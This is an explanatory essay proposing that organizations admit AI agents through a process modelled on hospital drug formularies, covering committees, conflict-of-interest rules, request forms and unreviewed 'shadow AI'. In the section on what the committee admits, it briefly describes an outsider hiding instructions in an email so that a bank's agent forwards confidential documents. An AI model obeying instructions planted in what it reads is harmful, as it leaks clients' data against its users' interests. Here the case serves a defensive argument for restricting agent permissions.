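# Hospital drug formularies as a model for deciding which AI agents an organization admits

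## What a hospital formulary is and why it is proposed for AI agents

A hospital formulary is the continually updated list of drugs available in a hospital, together with the policies on their use. A standing committee of physicians, pharmacists and other staff decides which drugs to add, under what conditions, and which to remove. American hospitals have worked in roughly this way since the mid-twentieth century. In 2026 several writers on medical AI proposed that hospitals keep a similar list of AI tools. A bank or an airline could also use such a list to decide which AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, with some freedom over how) may work inside it.

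The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), the professional association of hospital pharmacists, publishes guidelines that define the terms. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) describes a formulary as a list of drugs together with policies on how to use them, decision-support tools for prescribers, and the devices that go with the drugs. The *formulary system* is the continuing process by which a hospital sets those policies and picks the drugs that are "most medically appropriate, safe, and cost-effective" for its patients. The pharmacy and therapeutics committee, a committee of the medical staff, manages this process and advises both doctors and administrators. The leaders of the medical staff give its policies final approval. The committee covers blood products, contrast dyes for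 scans and herbal remedies as well as ordinary medicines. UCSF Health's *Formulary management*, which describes the work of one such committee, lists requests for new medications first among the proposals the committee reviews.

A formulary sets policy for groups of patients and leaves decisions about individual patients to the doctor. *Lecture 2—What Is a Formulary, Anyway?* (Parrish, 2018) gives the example of people recovering from bowel surgery. The formulary can rank the antibiotics most likely to prevent infection in these patients, but the clinician still chooses each patient's treatment and judges whether that patient is an exception. Parrish, a pharmacist who has served on and chaired many formulary committees, adds that many physicians have nonetheless believed that formularies interfere with their clinical judgment. Staff will probably make the same complaint about a list of approved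 AI tools.

### From stock list to system of policies

Ciccarello and colleagues trace the first formularies to rudimentary drug lists that the military drew up as early as the Revolutionary War, while Parrish begins with military lists of the 1940s. The lists spread during the 1950s. Pharmacists and their hospitals wrote policies that allowed a pharmacist to dispense a generic equivalent when the doctor had ordered a brand, and in the late 1950s ASHP's minimum standard for hospital pharmacies called for a formulary system. Substitution raised the question of whether a pharmacist had the authority to change a doctor's order. Hospitals dealt with this in the 1960s by getting doctors' consent in advance, and ASHP and the American Hospital Association issued joint statements on the legality of the arrangement.

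In 1965 two outside bodies made formularies hard for hospitals to avoid. Medicare, the new federal insurance program for older Americans, listed a formulary among its conditions for paying hospitals, and the organization that accredits hospitals, now the Joint Commission, began requiring an active pharmacy and therapeutics committee. Even so, Ciccarello and colleagues observe, formularies typically remained just lists of what the pharmacy had in stock. They credit the wider acceptance of formularies to research on the clinical and economic value of well-designed ones, which had appeared by the 1980s, first from hospitals and then from outpatient care. Over time the lists grew into the systems of medication-use policies that hospitals run today.

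So the mandate produced lists and committees fairly quickly, but the policies that make a list useful took decades. AI governance in hospitals is at an even earlier stage. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and clinician group, have jointly recommended that hospitals set up AI governance committees, test AI models on local data and keep monitoring them. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the Joint Commission has not yet made any of these steps a condition of accreditation.

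### The two gates

A national regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, decides whether a company may sell a drug. Each hospital then decides whether to use it. Parrish therefore describes today's formularies as a subset of the products that regulators have approved.

Approval allows a drug to be sold, but it does not establish which of several approved antibiotics best suits the infections common on a hospital's wards, or whether a more expensive one is worth the price. For now, the hospital's committee has to make those comparisons. Parrish reports a long-standing worry that too little research compares drugs with one another, and suggests that a future amendment to federal drug law might bring relative safety and efficacy into public policy.

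The hospital's decision also relies partly on the regulator's. When the FDA has judged a generic drug bioequivalent to the original, Ciccarello and colleagues see no need for the committee to approve it again, though they still want someone to check for hazards such as a name that staff could confuse with another. For products the regulator hasn't approved, such as herbal supplements, the hospital may need its own policy. Most AI agents are like herbal supplements in this respect. Hospital committees can rely on state licensing when they appoint a doctor, Palmieri and colleagues note, but no such agency exists for AI. A formulary is still possible without one. Formularies existed before the regulator they now depend on, and Parrish recalls that early ones standardized the names and recipes of natural remedies with little or no government involvement.

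### Why admitting an agent differs from buying software

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, accounts and data to carry out tasks in several steps, with some freedom to choose its actions. In an example from the business school IMD, a banker asks an agent to "summarize this deal pipeline and draft talking points for tomorrow's client meeting". The agent divides the task into steps, uses other software, and drafts the content.

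Buying an agent differs from buying the database in which the bank records its deals. The bank can examine the database's features, price and security before signing, and an employee then reads the records and decides what to do with them. An agent makes some of those choices itself. If its account can search the email archive, it may draw on confidential messages about a different client. If it can send mail, the talking points may reach the client before the banker has read them. Both can happen without a fault in the product because they depend on what the bank allowed the agent to access, so a review of the product alone would not reveal these risks.

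IMD compares a fixed workflow to a recipe and an agent to a chef improvising, and warns that improvisation makes accountability difficult. It advises considering workflows before agents. A committee that keeps a list of approved agents can follow this advice by rejecting an agent when a simpler program would do the job, much as a hospital's drug committee can reject a new drug that adds nothing to the existing one.

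Agents also change after purchase. The consultancy Bain points out in *Agentic AI governance* that the software beneath an agent is assembled only when the agent runs, and that suppliers update it on schedules the organization does not set. An agent the bank approves in March may run on a different model in April. The organization should therefore admit an *agent configuration*, the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, data, permissions and task. If the deal-pipeline agent has read-only access to one database and the bank then lets it send email, it becomes a different configuration and needs a new decision. *Admission* is the organization's decision to let a configuration operate, with or without conditions.

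Hospitals already have to govern AI agents that take actions themselves. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes agents that ask insurers to authorize treatment, with a person who nominally supervises but does not approve each action. It adds that most academic medical centers designed their AI governance for systems that give advice. Their procedures cover how to validate a model's output and show it to clinicians, but provide little guidance on systems that act.

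### Who has proposed an AI formulary

Proposals for a hospital service devoted to AI predate proposals for an AI formulary. In 2022, *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* called for a new medical specialty with ultimate accountability for clinical AI, drawing on earlier suggestions of "algorithmic stewardship" and a "Department of Clinical AI". These plans addressed who should do the work, but not what kind of record or list the new specialists would keep.

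The phrase "institutional AI formulary" appears in a June 2026 white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) use it in the heading of a single paragraph, which gives a chief health AI officer the job of vetting new models, monitoring those in use and phasing out the ones that perform badly. They also want hospitals to check that clinicians use the models properly in daily practice, which they compare to clinical pharmacists monitoring drug use on the wards. They argue for central control because hospital departments often choose their own technology, so nobody sees the risk across the whole organization. That is a good reason to have a list, but the paragraph sets no standard of evidence for adding a model to it and describes no grades of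 listing. Two of the paper's other recommendations look more like formulary practice: a governance committee that includes clinicians and patients, and a certificate for surgeons who use particular AI tools.

Ömer Atli, an emergency physician, uses "shadow formulary" for something else: the AI tools that clinicians already use without anyone's review. Christopher Hutchins, a former health system data executive, reports the phrase in the newsletter AI Health Pulse and bases a procedure on it. Hutchins argues that staff have in effect already drawn up a list, so the hospital should first find out what is on it through an anonymous survey and department meetings where nobody risks discipline for an honest answer. The hospital should then admit some tools conditionally. For these, it provides the account, negotiates the data terms, lists the permitted and prohibited tasks, and sets a review date.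 It replaces other tools with an approved equivalent or removes them with an explanation. The procedure goes further than the SAGES paragraph by specifying what an entry on the list would contain. However, it is Hutchins's own, and Hutchins runs a consultancy that sells help with this kind of work.

The comparison with experimental drugs comes from *Clinicians wouldn’t ‘just try’ an experimental drug — so why AI?* (Fulcher, 2026), an article on the trade site Digital Health. Fulcher recalls a night as a newly qualified pharmacist when intensive care called at one in the morning with an urgent dosing question. Ten years ago, finding the answer took half an hour with guidelines and research papers. Today, Fulcher admits, a pharmacist would be tempted to ask an AI tool on a smartphone. Fulcher concludes that hospitals need an approved tool that is as easy to reach as the unapproved one. The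 article mentions formularies only in its closing lines, as an example of how pharmacy makes products earn trust. Fulcher works for Wolters Kluwer, which sells decision-support software to hospitals, and so has a commercial interest in this recommendation.

In SeamlessMD's *Why deleting EHR alerts is the safest thing you'll do this year*, Hasan Ahmad, a physician at the Parkview health system, focuses on a different part of the formulary model, the pharmacy's practice of planning for removal. He argues that AI committees decide what gets in but nobody discusses what should come out, even though models drift and vendors change their products within a year.

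All of these proposals are short and concern AI tools for clinical work. The one that deals squarely with agents is *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an August 2026 editorial from a hospital in Costa Rica. Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) start from MIRA, a research system that ordered tests and prescribed medicines for simulated patients inside a copy of an electronic record system. They want hospitals to sort what such agents do by clinical risk. Summarizing a medication history would count as lower risk, while starting a treatment or changing a dose would need sign-off from both a pharmacist and the prescriber. They do not think every hospital needs a new AI committee for this, because existing bodies, including pharmacy and therapeutics committees, could set the review rules, monitor incidents and restrict unsafe functions. The formulary is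 more than an analogy here, because an agent that prescribes is part of how the hospital uses drugs. The argument therefore does not extend to an agent that drafts talking points for a bank. They describe the framework as their own proposal, and nobody has yet validated it prospectively.

The viewpoint *Before ‘Shadow AI’ becomes the next Shadow IT* (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026) proposes that hospitals treat agents like medical trainees, who do real work under supervision, rather than like drugs on a formulary.

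### What organizations have tried

The closest thing to a working formulary for software is the "digital health formulary" that Express Scripts, which manages drug benefits for employers and insurers, launched for 2020. Muoio, in *Express Scripts details programs, companies selected for its digital health formulary*, reports that hundreds of companies showed interest and that Express Scripts reviewed more than 70 candidates. It chose 15 programs, for conditions such as diabetes, asthma and insomnia, and listed each as a preferred or an alternative option. The reviewers weighed clinical research first, then usability, then financial value. Many young companies fell short on privacy and security. Evernorth (2022), the parent company of Express Scripts, later announced five additions, including programs for anxiety and opioid use disorder. Evernorth's *Digital Health Formulary* describes a review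 panel of pharmacists, physicians, user-experience experts and health researchers.

This shows that reviewers can sort a crowded software market by stated criteria, but it is weaker evidence for agents. Express Scripts was choosing health apps for its clients to offer patients, and it did not have to decide what an app could do with a company's accounts and files. It also collected payment for the services on its list, the kind of financial interest that a hospital drug committee member would have to declare.

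For agents in general, the closest counterparts to a formulary have other names. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) sets out an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", a structured record that an organization fills in to decide whether to deploy an agent and then uses to monitor it. The consultancy Deloitte, in *Scaling AI agents*, recommends an internal marketplace of vetted agents that departments can draw from. Software vendors sell agent registries; Atlan's *What is an AI agent registry* describes one in which every agent has a status of draft, pending, approved or deprecated. Atlan also quotes Lauren Woods, chief information officer of Southwest Airlines, who says the airline reduced duplicated work by moving from dozens of scattered agents and tools to a single catalog. This is a customer's testimonial, and a reduction in duplicated work is not evidence that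 the agents in the catalog are safe.

The University of Saskatchewan's *Approved Artificial Intelligence (AI) Software* (2025) is a plainer, one-page list. It names four products for general administration, including ChatGPT, and ten that write up doctors' notes, and briefly describes what each group is for. It resembles the formularies of the 1960s, which recorded little more than what the pharmacy stocked. Many hospitals may not have even that. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84 percent of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10 percent kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics.

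### The steps of the procedure

In the system that Ciccarello and colleagues describe, a drug goes through these steps:

1. A clinician requests the drug and discloses any financial ties to its maker.
2. Reviewers write the drug review document, a standard summary of evidence, safety and cost.
3. The committee lists the drug, lists it with restrictions, or rejects it.
4. The hospital builds the decision into its electronic ordering system and informs staff.
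5. Prescribers apply for an exception when a patient needs a drug that is not on the list.
6. The hospital checks how staff are using the drug, 6 to 12 months after listing if misuse or harm is likely.
7. The committee changes the listing or removes the drug when new information warrants it.

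## Who decides, and how requests reach them

### The drug committee and its charter

UCSF Health, the hospital system of the University of California, San Francisco, has a pharmacy and therapeutics committee that makes recommendations to its Executive Medical Board. Under the committee's published charter, the board appoints 15 voting members for two-year terms. The committee includes physicians, pharmacists, nurses and other health professionals, and meets once a month for 85 minutes. Eight subcommittees, for areas such as antibiotics, cancer and medication safety, prepare recommendations for the committee.

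At a meeting, one member proposes a motion, another seconds it, and the committee discusses it. Members then have at least three days to vote online. A quorum is a third of the committee, and a motion passes if that many members approve it, so five members out of 15 can recommend a drug for the whole hospital. This is probably harmless for most drugs, because a doctor still has to prescribe the drug to one patient at a time. An agent can start acting as soon as someone switches it on, so a committee that admits agents should require a majority, at least for agents that can send money or delete records.

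The chair and the formulary coordinator control much of what reaches the members. They set the agenda together and put routine items they don't expect to need discussion on a separate "consent agenda". The chair and the committee's secretary can also decline to review a request, for instance because the clinical evidence is too thin. The coordinator circulates the evidence before each meeting and passes the decisions on to the people who have to carry them out. An organization setting up an agent committee should create a coordinator's post too, rather than rely on volunteers, because a committee that meets for an hour and a half a month has no time to prepare the cases it decides.

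Ciccarello and colleagues list what a committee's rules should cover, including term limits, a quorum, whether members may delegate their votes, and a way to appeal decisions. UCSF's charter has no appeals clause, though a doctor whose request fails can presumably take it to the Executive Medical Board, since the committee only makes recommendations. An agent committee needs an appeals process more than a drug committee does, because the person whose request is rejected will often be a senior manager with a budget, who will otherwise take the matter privately to the chief executive. A written appeal to the body above the committee, with the committee's reasons attached, at least leaves a record.

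UCSF keeps the committee's minutes confidential and treats them as protected from legal discovery. A bank's committee would not ordinarily have that protection, so its members may be more guarded about what they put in writing.

### Why a vendor may not write the request

Any UCSF clinician may ask the committee to consider a drug, but a drug company's representative may not. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend the same rule and add that the clinician should complete the application independently. Whoever writes a request chooses the problem, the patients and the alternatives the committee will consider, and a company would naturally choose the problem its product solves.

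There is also evidence that contact with drug companies affects which drugs doctors request. Chren and Landefeld (1994), in *Physicians' Behavior and Their Interactions with Drug Companies*, compared all 40 physicians who had requested a formulary addition at a university hospital between January 1989 and October 1990 with 80 randomly chosen colleagues who had made no request. Of the 120, 105 answered a survey about their dealings with drug companies. Physicians who had made requests had 5.1 times the odds of having accepted company money to attend or speak at symposia or to do research (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 13.2).

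The link was also specific to particular companies. Physicians who had met a company's representatives had 13.2 times the odds of having requested one of its drugs as physicians who had not. For those who had accepted the company's money, the odds ratio was 19.2, but this estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 2.3 to 156.9). Chren and Landefeld also compared each physician's requests across companies. Physicians were more likely to request drugs from companies whose representatives they had met (odds ratio 4.9) or whose money they had accepted (1.7) than from other companies.

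This last comparison counts against the explanation that doctors who make requests are simply more active and know more people in industry, since that alone would not make their requests favor the companies they had met. But it doesn't show that the meetings caused the requests. A doctor who already liked a drug may have sought out its maker, and companies have good reason to visit the specialists most likely to use their products. A later review, *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, also found that meetings with representatives were associated with formulary requests.

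*Association between academic medical center pharmaceutical detailing policies and physician prescribing* (2017) covered 19 academic medical centers that restricted sales visits between 2006 and 2012. Prescribing of the promoted drugs fell modestly in six of eight major drug classes. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 centers that regulated gifts, restricted salespeople's access to the building and had a means of enforcement, but at only one of the eight that lacked at least one of these measures. The study measured prescribing, not formulary requests, and the centers chose their own policies. Even so, it suggests that an organization gains little from a rule about vendor gifts if salespeople can still visit freely and nobody enforces the rule.

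### Conflicts of interest on the committee

Voting members at UCSF disclose their financial ties once a year, including shares in drug companies and the employment of close relatives. A member with a conflict may contribute to the discussion after declaring it but should not vote. Another clause requires recused members, and the physician championing the request, to be absent during the deliberation and vote. Apparently, these people may speak beforehand but must then leave.

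Recent figures on payments to committee members cover the state boards that choose preferred drugs for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and hospital committees may differ. Dobbins, Bachhuber and Piper (2024), in *Payments From Pharmaceutical Companies to Medicaid Preferred Drug List Boards*, matched board members to a federal database of industry payments. Of the 345 members they could match and the database covered, 196 (57 percent) had accepted payments between 2019 and 2022. The payments reached 44 of the 47 boards and totaled $14.6 million, of which $13.2 million was for research. Most of the individual payments were for food and drink. Ten people received 77 percent of the non-research money.

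A rule against large payments would therefore remove a few of these members, while a rule against any payment would exclude more than half. States have mostly chosen neither. HMP Global Learning Network's *Conflicts of Interest and Medicaid Drug Selection Committees* summarizes a study of 27 conflict policies for these boards, of which 18 required disclosure at a stated frequency, 14 required members to recuse themselves, and four banned certain relationships. Arizona's Medicaid agency, AHCCCS, takes a middle course and excludes anyone whose industry payments exceed the national average, according to its *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form for Potential Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee Members*. Some hospitals are stricter. In Community Catalyst's *COI Toolkit on Pharmaceutical and Therapeutics Committees* (2014), the University of Mississippi Medical Center's director of pharmacy defends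 barring faculty with conflicts from its drug committee.

Somebody has to check disclosures. The Center for Public Integrity reported that a doctor told a Texas drug board "I have no financial disclosures" and then praised an antipsychotic. The drug's maker had paid the doctor more than $12,000 over the previous two years, according to the federal database of payments from drug and medical device makers. A bank has no equivalent database for the companies that sell it AI agents, so it has to ask its own staff precise questions about shares, consulting fees, paid trips, advisory roles and free usage credits. It should also ask who built the agent, because an engineer who has spent six months on an agent has a strong interest in its admission even if no vendor has paid them.

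### Who sits on hospital AI committees

Hospitals already have a separate body for each familiar kind of technology. Value analysis committees, for example, keep formularies of medical devices, according to *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023), a study based on interviews with 89 people in healthcare and related fields about adopting AI. Much of the AI now in development falls outside these bodies' responsibilities, and several hospitals have created a new committee for it.

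UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, began with a working group for each predictive model. According to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022), nobody could see all the models at once, so the health system put a single committee above the groups. Its members cover clinical work, data science, IT, operations and ethics, and include a law professor and staff from the diversity office. For each new application, the committee commissions a subcommittee that does the detailed checking and keeps meeting after the launch. Drug committees use expert panels in a similar way.

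At UCI Health in California, a proposal must first pass a procurement review. The vendor completes a long questionnaire on privacy, transparency and bias, and data scientists, AI researchers and IT staff check the answers. The proposal then goes to a committee that includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, compliance officers, lawyers and operational leaders, according to *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Deepti Pandita, who leads the committee, says everyone responsible for using or maintaining a tool "has a seat at the table". Members know how the work is done, but some of them will also want the tool. UCSF's drug committee handles this by hearing the requester and then deciding without them, and an AI committee could do the same.

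The veterans' hospital in Tampa, Florida, approved its AI committee's charter in July 2021. *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (2022) describes the committee's seven subcommittees, one of which evaluates commercial products for relevance, usability, risks, regulatory status, technical requirements and finances. But the committee's mission is to build the hospital's capacity in AI and create new applications, and members who are supposed to increase the use of AI will find it harder to turn a product down. North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont, also has one committee both promote and evaluate AI, because it has no innovation team or data science department. A larger organization can separate the two jobs by choosing a chair whose performance does not depend on how many agents go live.

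Patients are rarely voting members of these bodies. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes a separate advisory board of patients and community members at the Mayo Clinic, to which researchers and administrators can present AI projects. A bank could similarly consult the staff whose work an agent will change.

### What the committees can refuse and what they leave out

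The published record contains few refusals. When Liao and colleagues wrote, the UW Health committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one "non-deployment", a model that performed too poorly to go into clinical use. Weak proposals may have died before they reached the committee, or it may seldom turn anything down. At North Country, Batchelder and Dale, in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, write that the committee can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral. Outright rejection is not on the list. Deferral is gentler, but it leaves staff unsure whether to wait or look for something else, and a refusal with written reasons would be more use to them. (Batchelder runs the consultancy that sponsored the article. Dale co-chairs the hospital's committee.)

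UC Davis Health often approves a pilot and requires the project to return for a second review within a few months, or a year at most. *How health systems are tackling the rise of 'shadow AI'* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that a tool goes into full production only after this second review. The committee can therefore refuse a tool after seeing how it performs at the hospital, though by then some staff will have come to rely on it.

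The limits on what these committees review matter more for agents. UW Health's committee doesn't review models that aren't clearly connected to clinical care, such as one that predicts whether a bill will be paid. It may also exclude AI inside an approved medical device if the hospital can't modify the AI and its performance is already well known. North Country reviews administrative tools, but uses a faster process for those that play no part in diagnosis or other patient care decisions.

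These rules make sense for software that produces a prediction or a draft, because a wrong prediction about a bill harms nobody's health. They work badly for agents, because an administrative agent with access to the payment system can send money to the wrong account, and one that tidies appointment records can delete them. An agent committee should therefore set its scope by what the agent can do. An agent that only reads public documents could take the fast route in any department, while one that can pay, send, delete or change records should get a full review even if its work is clerical.

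### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

Joint Commission and CHAI's *Guidance on The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), which is national guidance for American hospitals, defines the scope more broadly. It includes tools used for scheduling, billing and insurance authorization as well as diagnosis, so an agent that requests authorization from insurers is covered. It also applies to tools that a hospital builds itself and to AI embedded in other products.

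The guidance has seven parts: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training. On governance, the Joint Commission and CHAI want each hospital to have a formal structure, at least one designated person with suitable technical expertise, and regular reports to its board. An existing body can fill this role if it draws on people from areas such as clinical care, IT, compliance, cybersecurity and incident reporting, as well as affected staff and patients. They also advise hospitals to check a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about patient care. For agents, this criterion has the same weakness as North Country's fast track.

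Compliance could be expensive. Palmieri and colleagues point out that nearly two thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that smaller hospitals are more likely to buy a product off the shelf and trust the vendor's assurances. They ask whether it makes sense for thousands of organizations to each do this work independently. The same question applies to banks that each assess the same popular agent.

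In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certificate for hospitals that can show suitable AI governance, monitoring and training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the program is voluntary and does not certify individual AI products. A certified hospital still has to decide about each tool itself. CHAI published its more detailed playbooks at about the same time, after working with more than 100 healthcare organizations. CHAI counts technology companies and start-ups among its nearly 3,000 member organizations, and Palmieri and colleagues report a concern that such a coalition could entrench the dominant vendors. Drug committees try to keep manufacturers from writing requests, and by that standard hospitals should be cautious about rules that vendors helped to write.

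### What exactly the committee admits

An entry in a hospital formulary covers a drug in a particular form for a particular use. Under UCSF's *Formulary Extensions & Changes to Existing Formulary Medications*, a clinician files a request to add an ointment when the hospital lists only the cream, or to use a listed drug for a new condition. Once the committee has approved a drug, the pharmacy department decides which strengths to keep in stock.

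Listing agents by product name, as the University of Saskatchewan does with AI software, would give an organization little information about what each agent can do. Suppose two teams at a bank use the same product. One connects it to public company filings, while the other connects it to client email and lets it send replies. An outsider could hide instructions in an email to the second team, and the agent might follow them and forward confidential documents. The first team's agent has no confidential documents and cannot send anything. Listing agents by their underlying model would not help either, since both teams use the same one.

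Approving each tool separately also fails, because the danger comes from combining them. Reading client email is fairly safe if an agent can't send anything out, and sending email is fairly safe if it has no access to confidential information, but an agent that can do both could leak what it reads. Organizations should therefore decide whether to admit the full agent configuration.

Staff at a large bank could build hundreds of slightly different agents, too many for a committee to discuss at a monthly meeting. The consent agenda would partly solve this problem. UCSF uses it for changes to existing entries that cost no more and are equally safe and effective. An agent committee could use it for a configuration that copies an admitted one and only removes permissions. A configuration that adds a permission would need discussion, and so might a new model version from the supplier.

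Many agents work through the account of whoever uses them, so one agent can in effect have several configurations. If forty employees use the same agent this way, it can read a junior analyst's files in one case and a managing director's in another. The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own account with fixed permissions. Where that is impossible, the entry should state which employees may use the agent, and the reviewers should assess it with the widest access that any of those employees has.

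### The request form

Drug request forms are a good starting point for an agent form. On UCSF's *Request for Formulary Consideration*, the requester names the manufacturer, the route of administration and the intended use, and lists drugs the hospital could remove in exchange. The requester also justifies any extra cost and discloses financial interests in the maker. UCSF's *New Medication/Therapy Request for Consideration* adds the current treatment, the expected number of patients and where they will receive the drug. The requester must attend the meeting as the drug's champion. On the *Formulary Inclusion Request* from UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, the disclosure covers two years and includes the makers of similar drugs. The committee also seeks the department chair's approval.

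The table below adapts these fields to an agent. The last column gives example entries for an imaginary bank team that wants summaries of its deals.

| Field | On a drug request | For the deal-summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requester and owner | Clinician who champions the drug; department chair | Banker who wants the agent; head of the team, who answers for its work |
| Task | Intended use | Summarize open deals and draft talking points for meetings |
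| Present method | Current treatment | An analyst spends two hours a week on it; a standard report covers half |
| Supplier and version | Manufacturer | Vendor, model version and a copy of the instructions |
| Tools and permissions | Route of administration | Reads the deal database; writes to one folder; has no access to email |
| Account | No counterpart | The agent's own account |
| Data | No counterpart | Deal records only; the vendor may not keep them or train on them |
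| Place and volume | Site of care; number of patients | One team of 12; about 40 summaries a week |
| Human check | No counterpart | A banker reads each draft; the IT desk can disable the account |
| Cost | Price, with reasons if it is higher | License, usage fees and the time spent checking drafts |
| What it replaces | Drugs the hospital could remove | An older summary tool |
| Financial ties | Ties to the maker and its rivals | The same, plus any part in building the agent |

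The "present method" field may save the committee the most work. If the standard report already covers half the task, extending it might be cheaper and safer than admitting an agent. Batchelder and Dale found that a similar form made requesters at North Country think about evidence and accountability as well as their enthusiasm for a product.

Under "tools and permissions", the requester should list everything the agent is able to do, including things its instructions forbid, such as sending email from an account that allows it. An agent may misread an instruction or follow a conflicting one that it finds in a document, but it can't use a permission that its account lacks.

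Few bankers will know the model version or the vendor's data terms, and their easiest option is to let the vendor fill in the form. UW Health's form avoids this by having two stages. The requester answers the basic questions, the committee considers whether the use is worth pursuing, and a subcommittee with the right expertise completes the rest. UCI Health and North Country put technical questions to the vendor in a separate questionnaire. An agent committee can combine the two approaches by having the employee explain the need, the vendor supply technical facts under its own name, and the organization's own experts check those facts. Ciccarello and colleagues advise "the utmost caution" with dossiers that manufacturers prepare, and a vendor's answers to a questionnaire deserve the same caution.

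### Finding the agents already at work

By the time an organization designs its request form, some agents will already be running without a review. Published figures give only a rough idea of how much staff use AI tools or agents that their organization has not reviewed, a practice often called shadow AI. Becker's Hospital Review cites a study by Prompt Security in which companies typically had 67 generative AI tools in use, 90 percent of them without proper licensing or approval. Prompt Security sells software for controlling such tools, so it has an interest in a high number. The study covered companies in general, and most of the tools it counted may be chatbots that take no actions.

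A vendor also helped produce the figure that 10 percent of health systems have an automated inventory. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* takes it from a survey by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, and Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals. The share with some kind of inventory is probably higher, because a hospital that keeps its inventory in a spreadsheet would not count among the 10 percent. Neither figure measures how many agents are running.

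Agents inside purchased software are hard to find because they may arrive in an update, without a new purchase. Jason Adams, who directs data and analytics strategy at UC Davis Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that even the people requesting a product often don't know that it contains AI. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their committee may miss AI embedded in a broader product that isn't marketed as an algorithm. North Country's new records system is due to go live in spring 2027, and Batchelder and Dale expect its supplier to have released many more AI features by then. UCI Health runs its own second check on algorithms that come with its records system. An organization can ask each of its software suppliers which features can take actions, whether they are on by default and who can turn them on. When it renews a contract, it can require notice before the supplier adds another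 such feature.

Agents that staff build themselves call for a different search. Liao and colleagues are confident that they know about every model built at UW Health, because the informatics and IT departments take part in such projects. That is plausible for a predictive model that needs a connection to the hospital's records. It's much less plausible for agents, since an office worker can now build one in an afternoon without asking IT for anything. The IT department can still look for traces:

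- the list of agents in the administrator's view of the company's office software
- permissions that employees have granted to outside applications
- access keys and automated accounts that have no obvious owner
- expense claims for AI subscriptions

None of these will reveal an agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop with copied files, so the organization can only learn about it by asking.

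For each agent it finds, the organization should record the owner, task, account and permissions. It then has to decide how to treat agents that predate the rules. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, applies its policy to existing tools as well as new ones and is building a registry of both. UW Health puts older applications through a shortened review. A shortened review is reasonable if somebody has kept a record of the agent's errors. Without that record, a year of use shows only that nobody noticed a problem. The committee should start with agents that can make payments, send messages or delete data, and limit them to read-only access until it has reviewed them.

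### Amnesty or a ban

How much staff disclose will depend on the consequences they expect. The anonymous survey that Hutchins recommends works well for learning which chatbots are popular, but for agents the committee also needs to know whose account each one uses and what it can reach. Employees therefore have to give their names, so they need a credible promise of leniency.

There are good arguments for a ban. It is easy to explain, and it makes clear that the hospital does not accept patient data going to a company it has no contract with. Staff can also mistake an amnesty for approval and carry on as before. And if a nurse admits under an amnesty to giving patient records to an outside agent, the hospital can promise not to punish the nurse, but it may still have to investigate and inform the patients.

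However, a ban alone gives people who already use agents a reason to hide them, much as some prescribers find ways around drug restrictions. It also does nothing about the work that led them to use an agent. The employees with the most useful information would have the most to lose by coming forward. Nobody seems to have directly compared the two approaches in practice, so the choice rests mainly on this reasoning.

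On balance a short amnesty is better, if it covers only past use. The organization could give staff six weeks to register their agents without penalty. During that time it would switch off any that send confidential data to an outside company without a contract, and let low-risk ones continue until the committee has reviewed them. It could also use technical blocks, as at North Country, where the AI committee works with IT on safeguards that stop staff from entering patient data into public AI tools. After the six weeks, running an unregistered agent would be an ordinary breach of policy. By then the committee needs to have admitted at least a few agents for the most common tasks, or staff will have registered their agents only to lose them.

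## Judging the evidence before admission

Once a hospital accepts a request, a reviewer, often a pharmacist, writes the drug review document for the committee. Ciccarello and colleagues ask reviewers to follow a fixed format, cite a source for each finding and label opinion as opinion. The reviewer may also recommend a decision. A committee that reviews AI agents needs a similar document, but it will be harder to write. Most agents have no published evidence comparable to the drug trials a reviewer can look up, so the organization has to do much of the testing itself.

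### The parts of a drug review document

In July 2021 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for American veterans, reviewed aducanumab, an Alzheimer's antibody that clears deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. VA Pharmacy Benefits Management Services' *Aducanumab Monograph* (2021) begins with the FDA's approval of the drug the month before and the grounds for it. The FDA had relied on the loss of amyloid on brain scans, which is a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for benefit to the patient.

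The next part covers the evidence that the drug works. Biogen, the manufacturer, had run two randomized trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients each. Clinicians rated patients on an 18-point dementia scale at the start and after 18 months. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 1.35 points and those on placebo by 1.74, so the drug slowed the decline by 0.39 points, or 22 percent. In ENGAGE, the high-dose patients did very slightly worse than the placebo group.

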